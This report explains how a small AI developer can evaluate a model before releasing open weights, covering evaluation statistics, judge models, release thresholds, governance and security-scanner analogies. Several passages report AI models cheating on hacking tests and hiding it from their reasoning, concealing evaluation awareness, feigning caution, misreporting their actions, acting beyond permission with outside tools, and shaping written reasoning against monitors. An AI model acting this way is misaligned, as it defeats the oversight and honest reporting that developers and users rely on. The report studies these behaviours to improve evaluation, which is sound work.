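Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that their model recognises the test, and that a model that does so mentions it 30% of the time. After reading a transcript with no mention, they should lower their estimate only to about 41% ($0.35/0.85$). Reading more transcripts would help only if each one provided independent evidence. If the model never mentions recognising a test, none of the transcripts will show whether it did.

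Results on cheating suggest that what models write often omits important information. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines how much reasoning to write. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action. Asking afterwards did not solve the problem either, as AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A reviewer can at least find the command a model used to cheat, but awareness may leave no trace.

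The trade publication Forkast goes further and writes that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned not to reveal when it knows it is being tested. A reader can't tell from a transcript whether a model hid its awareness or didn't notice the test. Forkast also describes an Apollo Research test in which the model completely misjudged what was being measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the evaluation. So a model may recognise a test and still fail to give the reassuring answer. Dubois and colleagues list how to detect evaluation awareness among the field's open questions, so hiring a specialist would not have given the company a reliable way to do it.

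### What luck can explain

The engineers also test whether their model deletes a user's files without permission. It never does so in 50 independent trials. That is too few to rule out a fairly common fault, so the engineers can't conclude that the model doesn't delete files.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, they can ask how high the true rate $p$ could be before 50 clean attempts in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

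$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{50} = 6\%$$

At a rate of 6%, a customer who gave the model ten such opportunities would have a 46% chance of losing files at least once ($1-0.94^{10}$). The true rate may be zero, but the test has not shown that. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives the upper limit for any reasonably large test, so the engineers would need about 300 clean attempts to lower it to 1%. The attempts also have to be independent, and five attempts at each of ten situations give less information than one attempt at each of 50.

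The comparison with GLM-5.2 needs a different calculation. If the engineers treat 70 and 64 as unrelated scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

$$6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{70 \times 30}{100}+\frac{64 \times 36}{100}} \approx 6 \pm 13$$

GLM-5.2 could therefore be anywhere from 19 points better to 7 points worse. But both models attempted the same challenges, so the engineers can use the paired formula that Abbas and colleagues recommend. Suppose both models completed 62 challenges and both failed 28. They disagreed on only ten, of which GLM-5.2 completed eight and the company's model two. The standard deviation of the differences is about 0.31, and the paired interval is

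$$6 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{31}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 6 \pm 6.1$$

This interval, from −0.1 to +12.1, is about half as wide but still just includes zero. The result is compatible with no difference between the models and also with a 12-point lead for GLM-5.2, but a beginner might wrongly report that there is no difference.

For the release, the engineers mainly need to know whether their model could be much more capable than GLM-5.2. Under the unpaired interval it could be up to 7 points better, which would be worrying, but under the paired interval the limit is only 0.1 points. The paired formula is rough with just ten disagreements, so a cautious engineer might allow for a point or two, but that is still much more reassuring than 7.

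No formula can correct for bad data, though, so each transcript matters when only a few challenges separate two models. If two of GLM-5.2's eight wins turn out to be cheats, its lead shrinks to four points, and the interval runs from about −1.5 to +9.5.

### Letting a judge model read the transcripts

AISI and the company Meridian Labs have built a free tool, Inspect Scout, that can search thousands of transcripts at once. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's "scanners", each of which looks for one thing. Ready-made scanners cover refusals, signs of evaluation awareness, and attempts to use a command missing from the sandbox. Some scanners match fixed text, and others send the transcript to a judge model with a question.

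Dubois and colleagues noticed refusals when they read some transcripts from a model that had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench. They first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but models refused in too many different ways for that to work. They then asked a judge model to sort each transcript into four categories, from no refusal to a complete refusal. In early trials, the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to rewrite its instructions.

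The researchers next compared the judge's answers with labels that a person had given to 400 transcripts. The judge chose the same category as the person, out of four, 99% of the time. The comparison also showed that the researchers' definitions did not cover models that gave up and said the challenge was unsolvable. They added these cases to the category of indirect refusals and ran the scanner again. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole check whenever the judge model changes, since another model may apply the same instructions differently.

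Judge models have other known weaknesses. They can miss details in the middle of a long transcript, favour longer answers and work by themselves or similar models, and report things that are not in the transcript. Making the judge quote the relevant lines helps with invented content, because a person can look up the quotes. AISI has also published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable a judge is.

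Even a judge with 99% accuracy can be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. Suppose the engineers scan 1,000 transcripts for successful cheating and, as on Cybench, only three contain it. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the honest transcripts, it will flag about ten of them, so roughly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. The engineers would have to read all 13 or so flagged transcripts to find the real cases, which takes much less time than reading 1,000. CAISI works this way, and people confirmed every successful cheat it reported.

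The engineers also have to read some transcripts that the judge did not flag, or they won't find out what it misses. Anyone can label a refusal, but labelling an attack as genuine or fake takes more knowledge, and the engineers' own labels may be wrong. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a partial remedy. CAISI gives the judge the intended solution to each task and examples of what counts as cheating. Three judge models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts cases with an average of at least 5.

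An engineer who had the intended solution could see that GPT-4o never used the flaw it was supposed to exploit, because the expert who wrote the solution had already done the difficult part. NIST encourages benchmark developers to distribute solutions in a machine-readable format, perhaps only on request to keep them out of models' training data.

### Following a very long run

A flagged transcript is hard to read when an agent works for days and hands tasks to other agents. In October 2026, AISI released a free tool that turns such a transcript into a timeline (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026, *Transect*). Ordinary code extracts facts such as token use and messages from the human operator, and a judge model labels what the agent was doing at each stage. A reviewer can click on a label to see the original passage.

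The researchers tried Transect on an agent that produced nearly 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. The agent used about three-quarters of them to draft and review the manuscript. Of the agent's 580 main outputs, the judge labelled only two as forming a hypothesis. A reader could easily conclude that the agent had hardly any ideas of its own.

Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label "weak evidence that the behaviour was absent", because the judge gave each output a single main label and may have missed hypotheses that appeared in the course of other work. The judge labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time in 82% of cases, but it could have repeated the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 did both the research and the labelling, which is a concern if models favour their own work. Only separate labels from human experts could show how often the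 judge was right.

AISI's announcement, *Transect* (2026), also warns that judge models "can be wrong or misleading" and tells reviewers to inspect the passages behind the labels. The timeline would quickly show the company that a model had used most of its budget installing software. But long runs are so expensive that testers often have only a few, and the timeline would not make up for the small sample. The engineers' hacking challenges are probably short enough for Scout alone.

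### Statistical models of the questions

The paired interval treats every challenge alike, although some are harder or more informative than others. NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, sets out a statistical approach that accounts for these differences. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Many testers overlook this distinction. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the tester might have happened to pick easy questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

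The engineers need generalized accuracy because real attacks will target servers other than the 100 in their test. AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other sciences that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals than with simple averages. The difficulty estimates can also reveal faulty questions.

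The method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which can matter a great deal for safety. Two models can both score 50% if one always completes the same half of the challenges and the other has a 50% chance on each. An attacker who can try each challenge ten times will still complete only half the challenges with the first model, but about 99.9% with the second ($1-0.5^{10}$).

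An engineer can fit such a model with standard statistical software, but someone still has to choose its assumptions and check that they suit the data. The method can't show whether capture-the-flag puzzles resemble a small business's systems, which is a question of construct validity.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply a related method from human exams to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They estimate the probability that a model gives the safe answer as

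$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a question with $b=0$, take two models with abilities of −1 and 1. If $a=0.5$, they have a 38% and a 62% chance of answering safely, so one answer reveals little about which model gave it. If $a=3$, the chances are 5% and 95%.

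For several of the benchmarks, a test of about ten questions, each chosen to be informative given the previous answers, produced nearly the same result as the full test and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. A small company could not create these short tests itself because that requires results from many models, but it could use them once the researchers had published the values for each question.

The study also shows how a single safety score can mislead. Three separate abilities explained 77% of the variation between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Models that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If the company trained its model to refuse more, its score for refusing harmful requests would rise and its score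 for answering harmless ones would fall. An average of the two might not change, and a developer that published only the refusal score would appear to have made its model safer even if the model had mainly become stricter.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for models that pretend to be safer than they are. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only on certain questions. This pretense can produce an odd pattern of results, such as passing hard questions while failing easy ones. A statistical check caught at least 80% of these cases but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When a model was extra cautious on every question, the pattern could look normal, and the researchers had to compare it with an earlier estimate of the model's ability. The company has no earlier estimate for a new model. The researchers describe the deception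 they can detect as naive, and their experiment covered refusals, so it offers little evidence about whether the check would catch a model that hides its skill at hacking.

### Errors that a careful novice would catch

None of these studies measured how many mistakes beginners found with the tools, so this table is an estimate of what the two engineers could manage.

| Source of error | What the engineers can do | What they may still miss |
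|---|---|---|
| Refusals, timeouts and broken tools | Run Scout, then read some flagged and unflagged failures | A sensible line of attack that the model dropped too soon |
| Cheating | Give the judge the intended solutions and read every success it flags | A shortcut in a challenge that has no written solution |
| Format | Ask a sample of questions both ways | Ways in which real customers differ from the test |
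| Evaluation awareness | Remove obvious clues, such as revealing folder names | Anything the model does not write down |
| Luck | Calculate the paired interval and the limit for a clean result | Challenges that do not resemble real targets |
| Judge error | Label a sample by hand before seeing the judge's labels | Mistakes in labels that need expert knowledge |

The engineers are most likely to catch errors that leave a visible trace, such as an apology or an error message. Most entries in the last column require someone who knows how attacks work, or a measurement that doesn't exist yet.

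The engineers can also use the paired comparison to decide which transcripts to read first. GLM-5.2 completed eight challenges that the company's model failed, so those challenges were probably solvable, and the engineers can compare the two transcripts for each one to find where their model went wrong. Transluce used Docent in the same way, to compare one model's failures with another's successes. If the company's model mistyped a command or ran out of time, the engineers can fix the setup and run the challenge again. They can show any failures they can't explain to a professional hacker, who could probably get through the transcripts in a day, since there are at most eight pairs.

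## What happens after a worrying result?

Suppose a professional hacker reads the transcripts and finds a fault in the setup that kept the company's model from using one of its tools. The engineers fix it and rerun all 100 challenges on both models. The company's model now completes 81 and GLM-5.2 completes 72, a difference too large to be chance. The company is days away from publishing a model that hacks better than the downloadable model it chose for comparison.

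Inspect saves both scores in a log. An engineer could add a few lines of code that print a warning when the company's model beats GLM-5.2, or that block the upload of the weights. But somebody has to choose the score that triggers the warning, and anyone with access to the code can delete those lines. To act on the result, the company needs a threshold chosen in advance, a remedy, a second test to confirm that the remedy worked, and someone with the power to delay the release.

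### Choosing a threshold before the test

The company never chose a threshold, so its staff have to interpret the score of 81 while hoping for a particular answer. The chief executive can argue that nine points is a small lead, that hacking puzzles are not real attacks, and that someone else will probably release a better model within weeks. These points may all be true, but nobody raised them when the company's model was behind.

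Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for paired thresholds, one for a risk indicator and one for a control indicator. A risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a score on hacking challenges, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the developer must pause until the control indicator reaches its own.

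The company could have written: "If our model beats GLM-5.2, we publish the weights only if testers who spend a day retraining it still cannot get working attack code." Inspect can measure the score needed for the first condition. Retraining usually removes refusals, so a model that beat GLM-5.2 would probably fail the second condition, and the company could not publish its weights. The company would have benefited from learning this before it promised customers a date.

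Both thresholds should follow from the developer's risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm it will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. A small company would struggle to do better, because it would have to estimate how many extra attacks a nine-point lead makes possible, and nobody has good data on that.

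A threshold also needs a standard of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this was enough for OpenAI to expand its testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A rule that required proof of these abilities would have taken effect later, or not at all.

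The choice of standard could also have changed the company's earlier result, when its model was six points behind. Suppose its rule had been to hold back the weights if the model could plausibly be more than three points better than GLM-5.2. The model would have passed using the paired interval, whose upper limit was 0.1 points, but failed using the unpaired interval, whose upper limit was 7. The rule has to specify which formula to use, or the company can pick whichever one gives the result it wants.

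Some companies set their thresholds below the dangerous level to gain time. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this works reliably, because it assumes that a model will show a milder ability, which serves as a warning, before it acquires the dangerous one. The two could appear together, or so close together that the developer misses the warning because both emerge between tests.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

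OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The Wall Street Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than the previous model in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

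Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps going when a task gets hard, and one that asks permission at every step is nearly useless. A test can count how often the model lied or acted without authorisation, but someone still had to decide what rate was acceptable.

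The thresholds in OpenAI's published framework would not have settled this. The April 2025 version calls for systematic tests in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, but not deception. A team that downloaded it and ran only those tests could have approved GPT-6.1 Astra.

To make the decision, OpenAI needed researchers who knew how to test for dishonesty and were willing to report what they found, someone senior who took the concerns seriously, and someone who could cancel a launch that was only weeks away. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides such work for the dangers it covers. An advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

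At the 30-person company, two engineers and the chief executive fill all these roles, and the chief executive also promised the release date. OpenAI could also wait more easily because it still had the previous Astra model to sell, while a small company may have no other product.

OpenAI does not hold back a model after every worrying result. It released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, after finding that the model had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports that OpenAI considered the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to trick into giving harmful help. OpenAI evidently judged that these improvements and new restrictions outweighed the harm to monitoring, but other specialists might have disagreed.

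### Finding a remedy and testing again

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and tightened its alignment standards. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. The extra monitoring also costs money; eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the resulting increase in computing during development at 20%.

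In another case, OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after a series of incidents on long tasks. It turned the failures into new tests, changed the model's training and the safeguards, and tested again. OpenAI found that when a model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. Checking behavior in real use matters because a developer can easily train a model to pass a test without fixing the underlying fault.

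The two engineers could copy part of this method. Whenever their model does something alarming, they can save the transcript and build a test from it. But they cannot check how a model behaves once strangers are running it on their own machines. They would also need new hacking challenges for the second test, because they have studied the first 100 closely.

Most of the obvious remedies don't suit an open-weight release. The entries in this table are estimates for the company's coding model.

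| Remedy | Would it still work after publication? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse attack requests | No, users can train the refusals away | A few days' work |
| Filter requests and ban suspicious accounts | No, this works only on the company's own servers | Continuous monitoring |
| Remove attack code from the training data and retrain | Partly, since someone could teach the skill again | Much of the original training cost, and perhaps a worse product |
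| Keep the weights private and sell access | The company would not publish | A broken promise and the cost of running servers |
| Wait for stronger open-weight models | Partly, since the model would add less to what attackers already have | Lost sales |

The third remedy is especially awkward for a coding model because programmers want help finding and fixing security flaws, and much of that knowledge is also useful for attacks.

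A remedy can also fail without anyone noticing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests or answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the gap had lasted eleven months. Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks. A single retest just before release would not reveal a safeguard that stopped working later.

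### Who has the power to stop a release

Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and don't specify who makes the final decision or who can veto it. At least half of the companies scored zero on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

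A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median score was 20%. Governance may be the easiest part for a small developer to improve, because the developer can copy rules for who decides what from older industries without waiting for a better science of testing. For example, it can write a rule that two named people must agree before it publishes model weights, which doesn't require anyone who knows how to hack.

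These ratings cover documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra even though its leadership can overrule its safety advisers. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues examined these powers in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). The leadership appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. When the study came out, the chief executive also helped lead the board committee that oversees those decisions.

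Coggins and colleagues examine who can overrule whom, and show that the framework depends heavily on one person's judgement. At a small company whose founder controls the board, a framework depends on one person even more. The paper also concludes that the framework "does not demand evaluation of any risks", partly because it is only a PDF file, but this is less useful because the same reasoning would apply to any company policy.

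Companies can also change their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. More recently, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's new policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records the exchange. Flexibility is useful when the science changes quickly, but it also makes it easier for a company to move a threshold that a model is about to cross.

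Many non-frontier developers have no framework to weaken. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai and three other developers had none. Some non-frontier developers, such as Cohere, do have one, though the score Cohere's framework received suggests that it commits the company to little.

It is hard to find clear cases in which a non-frontier developer published a worrying result and then changed its plans. Z.ai published a hacking-related score for GLM-5 but presented it only as a sign of skill, so it is not an example. Some developers may have changed their plans without saying so, since a small company gains little by announcing that it has dropped a model.

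### Agreeing with a conclusion but doubting the evidence

Even with specialists, the company could not be certain of its decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. One is that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and another is that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. A test score supports only a small part of such an argument.

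METR reviewed this section of Anthropic's report in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

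This disagreement did not affect the conclusion about the current models, but it could affect conclusions about the next ones. If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, it may stay low for a somewhat more capable model. But if it is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it has to be reassessed every time their abilities increase. A dashboard that displayed only "low risk" would not show which of these reasons applied.

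METR had raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR returned to the subject in November, with much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

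METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine that evidence, even though they had far more information than a score. A threshold for research acceleration is harder to apply than one for hacking challenges. But if experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a small company should prefer thresholds that leave little to interpret.

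The company would still gain a lot from reviewers like these. They could tell the chief executive which part of the case for release was weakest and what future change would make it fail. The engineers might reach the same conclusion about today's model without knowing that their conclusion depended on the model being bad at something.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In July 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release its first openly downloadable language model in years. With the release due the following week, it postponed the date indefinitely to run more safety tests. Chief executive Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The model, gpt-oss, came out that August.

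The 30-person company could do just as little about a mistake after publishing the weights. If it then discovered that its model could break into a common type of hospital server, it could only warn hospitals and remove its own download page. It needs a wider safety margin than a hosting company, which can repeat its tests as elicitation improves and add safeguards if necessary.

Waiting is valuable because the company cannot take back open weights if it finds a serious problem two months after publishing them. If it waits those two months and finds nothing, it loses two months of sales. Delay also reduces the benefits of open weights, since researchers and small businesses cannot use the model in the meantime, so this does not justify waiting forever.

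The company could sell access first and publish the weights later. It would learn what customers ask for and which safeguards they try to defeat, and stronger open-weight models might arrive before it had to decide whether to publish. But customers of a hosted service cannot retrain the model freely, so months without incident would be weak evidence of what a gang could do with the weights.

### Is a cheap test better than none?

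Supporters of free tools argue that a small team cannot realistically run a full evaluation. If the engineers had not spent two weeks with Inspect, the company would have published its model without testing it. Even a crude test might catch an obvious danger.

The opposing argument is that a clean result can make people less cautious. A chart showing a low score can reassure the chief executive, who might otherwise have been uneasy enough to call a specialist or postpone the release. Customers and other developers may also rely on the published score without knowing how little effort went into it.

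Both arguments can be correct for different companies. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and assume that a company always holds back a model when the test raises an alarm. Let $q$ be the share of developers that would delay a dangerous model if they had no test, and $r$ the share that would delay it even after a clean result. The test reduces the number of dangerous releases when

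$$(1-s)(1-r) < 1-q$$

Take 100 companies that each have a dangerous model, and a weak test that catches 40 of them.

| What the companies would do | Dangerous releases without the test | Dangerous releases with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the test raises an alarm | 100 | 60 |
| Half delay without a test, but none after a clean result | 50 | 60 |
| Half delay without a test, and 30% still do after a clean result | 50 | 42 |

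The test does harm only in the second row, where it makes companies less cautious overall. A better test would reverse that effect, and so would companies staying cautious after a clean result. If companies often ignored worrying results, the test would do less good in every row.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure $s$, $q$ and $r$. They could estimate $s$ by having novices test models whose dangerous abilities specialists already know. For $q$ and $r$, they could ask developers to write down their release plans, give a random half of the developers a cheap test to run on their models, and see whose plans change. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with AI developers.

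The indirect evidence suggests that $q$ is low at many companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral released the models covered in the Future of Life Institute's index without publishing any tests for dangerous abilities. They may have run tests in private, but the lack of public evidence did not stop them from releasing the models. OpenAI's delay in 2025 suggests a higher $q$, since doubt alone was enough to postpone a release. But OpenAI had safety staff who knew what remained untested, and the company in this example has no such staff.

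The cheap test is probably worth running if a company has promised a release date and would otherwise release its model without testing it. The case against the test is strongest for an open-weight developer that already has serious doubts and could afford outside help. False reassurance might lead that developer to skip the help and make a mistake it could not undo.

Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken" but do not guarantee safety. This suggests that a company could keep most of the benefit by letting a bad result stop a release without counting a good result in favour of one. If a clean result left everyone exactly as cautious as before, $r$ would equal $q$, and the test could never increase the number of dangerous releases. People find it hard to ignore good news, so it would help to write down any plans for outside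 review before the test starts.

### Decision rules that come with the tool

Toolmakers could supply a rule as well as a test. "Above this score, do not release the weights" would spare the engineers from inventing a threshold, and it would be easier for them to defend against a chief executive in a hurry. But the score depends on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing budget, so a company could stay below the limit by testing badly. A usable rule for hacking would need more detail:

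- **The test.** Run these 100 challenges offline, on a version of the model that does not refuse, with two scaffolds and a generous token budget.
- **The comparison.** Run a named reference model in the same way, and use the paired formula.
- **The consequence.** If the new model could plausibly be more than three points better, do not publish the weights until an outside specialist has read the transcripts.
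- **The limit of a pass.** A model that passes may still be dangerous in ways this test does not cover.

The three-point margin here is arbitrary. Specialists would have to set the actual margin and revise it as attackers and defenders change. They should also keep the reference model fixed until someone has studied the risks of a newer one, so that small increases don't add up from one release to the next.

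Even the largest companies find it hard to agree on such numbers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each agreed threshold. A short analysis, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model.

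The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers set their own risk thresholds, but it sets firmer requirements for what they do next. Developers who sign its safety chapter define measurable tiers of risk and decide which ones they will accept, with a safety margin. If a model's risk is unacceptable, they have to take appropriate action, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market, and then assess the risk again. They also have to make named parts of the organisation responsible for managing the risks, and give them enough staff, money and computing power to do so.

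These duties apply to few small companies. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models too. Under its 2025 guidance, a company that modifies such a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A two-person team fine-tuning a large open-weight model would almost never use that much. California's law on safety frameworks also applies only to large frontier developers, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

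The Code lets small and medium-sized companies that fall under the chapter comply in simpler ways, and they may be exempt from some of its reporting requirements. They still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release a model.

The 30-person company could write its own one-page version that lists the tests, the reference model, the result that would stop publication, and the name of someone with the authority to block it, preferably not the person who promised the release date. An outside director could fill that role without knowing how to read a transcript, as long as the engineers had to report the result directly to the director.

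## What do free security scanners show about teams with few specialists?

Ordinary software poses a similar problem, since few firms that run a website employ anyone to test its security by trying to break in. But for more than twenty years, firms have been able to download free security scanners, which automatically search software or networks for weaknesses. Researchers have measured what scanners find, whether developers act on the warnings, and whether organisations become safer. There seems to be no similar research on AI evaluation tools, so scanners are a useful guide to what a company can expect from free software when it has no specialist to run it.

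Supporters of open AI safety tools compare them to open security tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts, quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that the security community generally thinks publishing security tools does more good than harm. This is a reason to make the tools freely available, but it doesn't show that a team without specialists can use them well.

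### Three kinds of scanner

Most software contains a lot of code that its developers did not write. Dependency scanners such as Dependabot, a free tool from the code-sharing site GitHub, list these borrowed components, or "dependencies", and look up each one in a database of known flaws. Each entry in Dependabot's database gives the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and the versions that fix it, according to Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues in *Securing Dependencies*. If a project uses an affected version, Dependabot warns the developers and proposes an update to the lowest safe version, which they can accept or reject.

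A static scanner reads source code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as code that puts a visitor's text straight into a database command. A dynamic scanner attacks a running program from outside. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) describes how this works on a website. The scanner follows links to find every page and every box where a visitor can type. It enters hostile text in each box and reads the page that comes back. A database error, for example, suggests that the site treated the text as a command. Burp, one of the scanners in the study, found a flaw that the others missed. It sent a command that would keep the server busy and detected that the page took much longer to load.

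A dependency scanner only checks for flaws that somebody has already found. Static and dynamic scanners have to find new ones, which is closer to what the company's engineers are trying to do with their model.

### The security poverty line

In 2011, the security researcher Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the threshold below which a company cannot effectively protect itself, according to SC Media's *Influencer*. Levy, in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, lists the four things that Nather thought such organisations lack:

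- **Money** for tools, staff and services.
- **Expertise** to choose the tools, set them up and run them.
- **Capability** to make the changes. A firm that does not run its own network, for example, cannot secure it.
- **Influence** over suppliers, partners and the firm's own leaders.

A free scanner saves some money but does little about a team's other problems. Jisc's *Security Poverty* (2022), an account of a talk by Nather, points out that companies still have to pay skilled people to install, configure and run open-source software. A dashboard that shows an expert everything on a network may not help a part-time administrator who needs to find one problem and fix it. Beginners can't simply copy experts' choice of tools either, because experts disagree. When a survey asked security experts for the minimum set, their lists ranged from four tools to 31.

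By these standards, the 30-person company has plenty of capability, since it controls its own model and its engineers know how to change it. It lacks hacking expertise, and its engineers may not have enough influence to move a release date the chief executive has already promised.

### Do scanners find what people find?

Doupé and colleagues built a realistic photo-sharing website with 16 security flaws and tested it with 11 scanners, three of them free. Every scanner missed the same eight flaws. No scanner found more than six, even after a person guided it through the relevant pages. A group of students with average security skills found all but one.

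Some of the missed flaws were obvious to anyone who understood what the site was for. A shopper could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price fell to zero, but a scanner has no information about how a coupon should work. The administrator's username and password were both "admin". One scanner tried them and got in, but it reported no weakness, apparently because it had not detected that the login had worked.

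More expensive scanners did not always perform better. Burp cost about $190 and ranked above a scanner that cost at least $17,550. The best free scanner ranked sixth.

These scanners are more than 15 years old, but people also did well in a later study. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) tested OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two static and two dynamic scanners, with one free scanner in each pair. People also tested the system, both by following their own ideas (exploratory testing) and by working through written test cases based on a public security standard (systematic testing).

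| Method | More severe flaws | All flaws | Average flaws found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by people | 165 | 185 | 2.22 |
| Static scanners | 142 | 823 | 1.17 |
| Systematic testing by people | 32 | 37 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic scanners | 17 | 23 | 0.55 |

The totals exaggerate the advantage of exploratory testing, because 62 students took part in it. But exploratory testing also had the highest hourly rate, which is a fairer comparison. The testers were students on a graduate security course, so a company may not need a famous hacker to do better than a scanner. However, the students had some security training, which the company's engineers lack.

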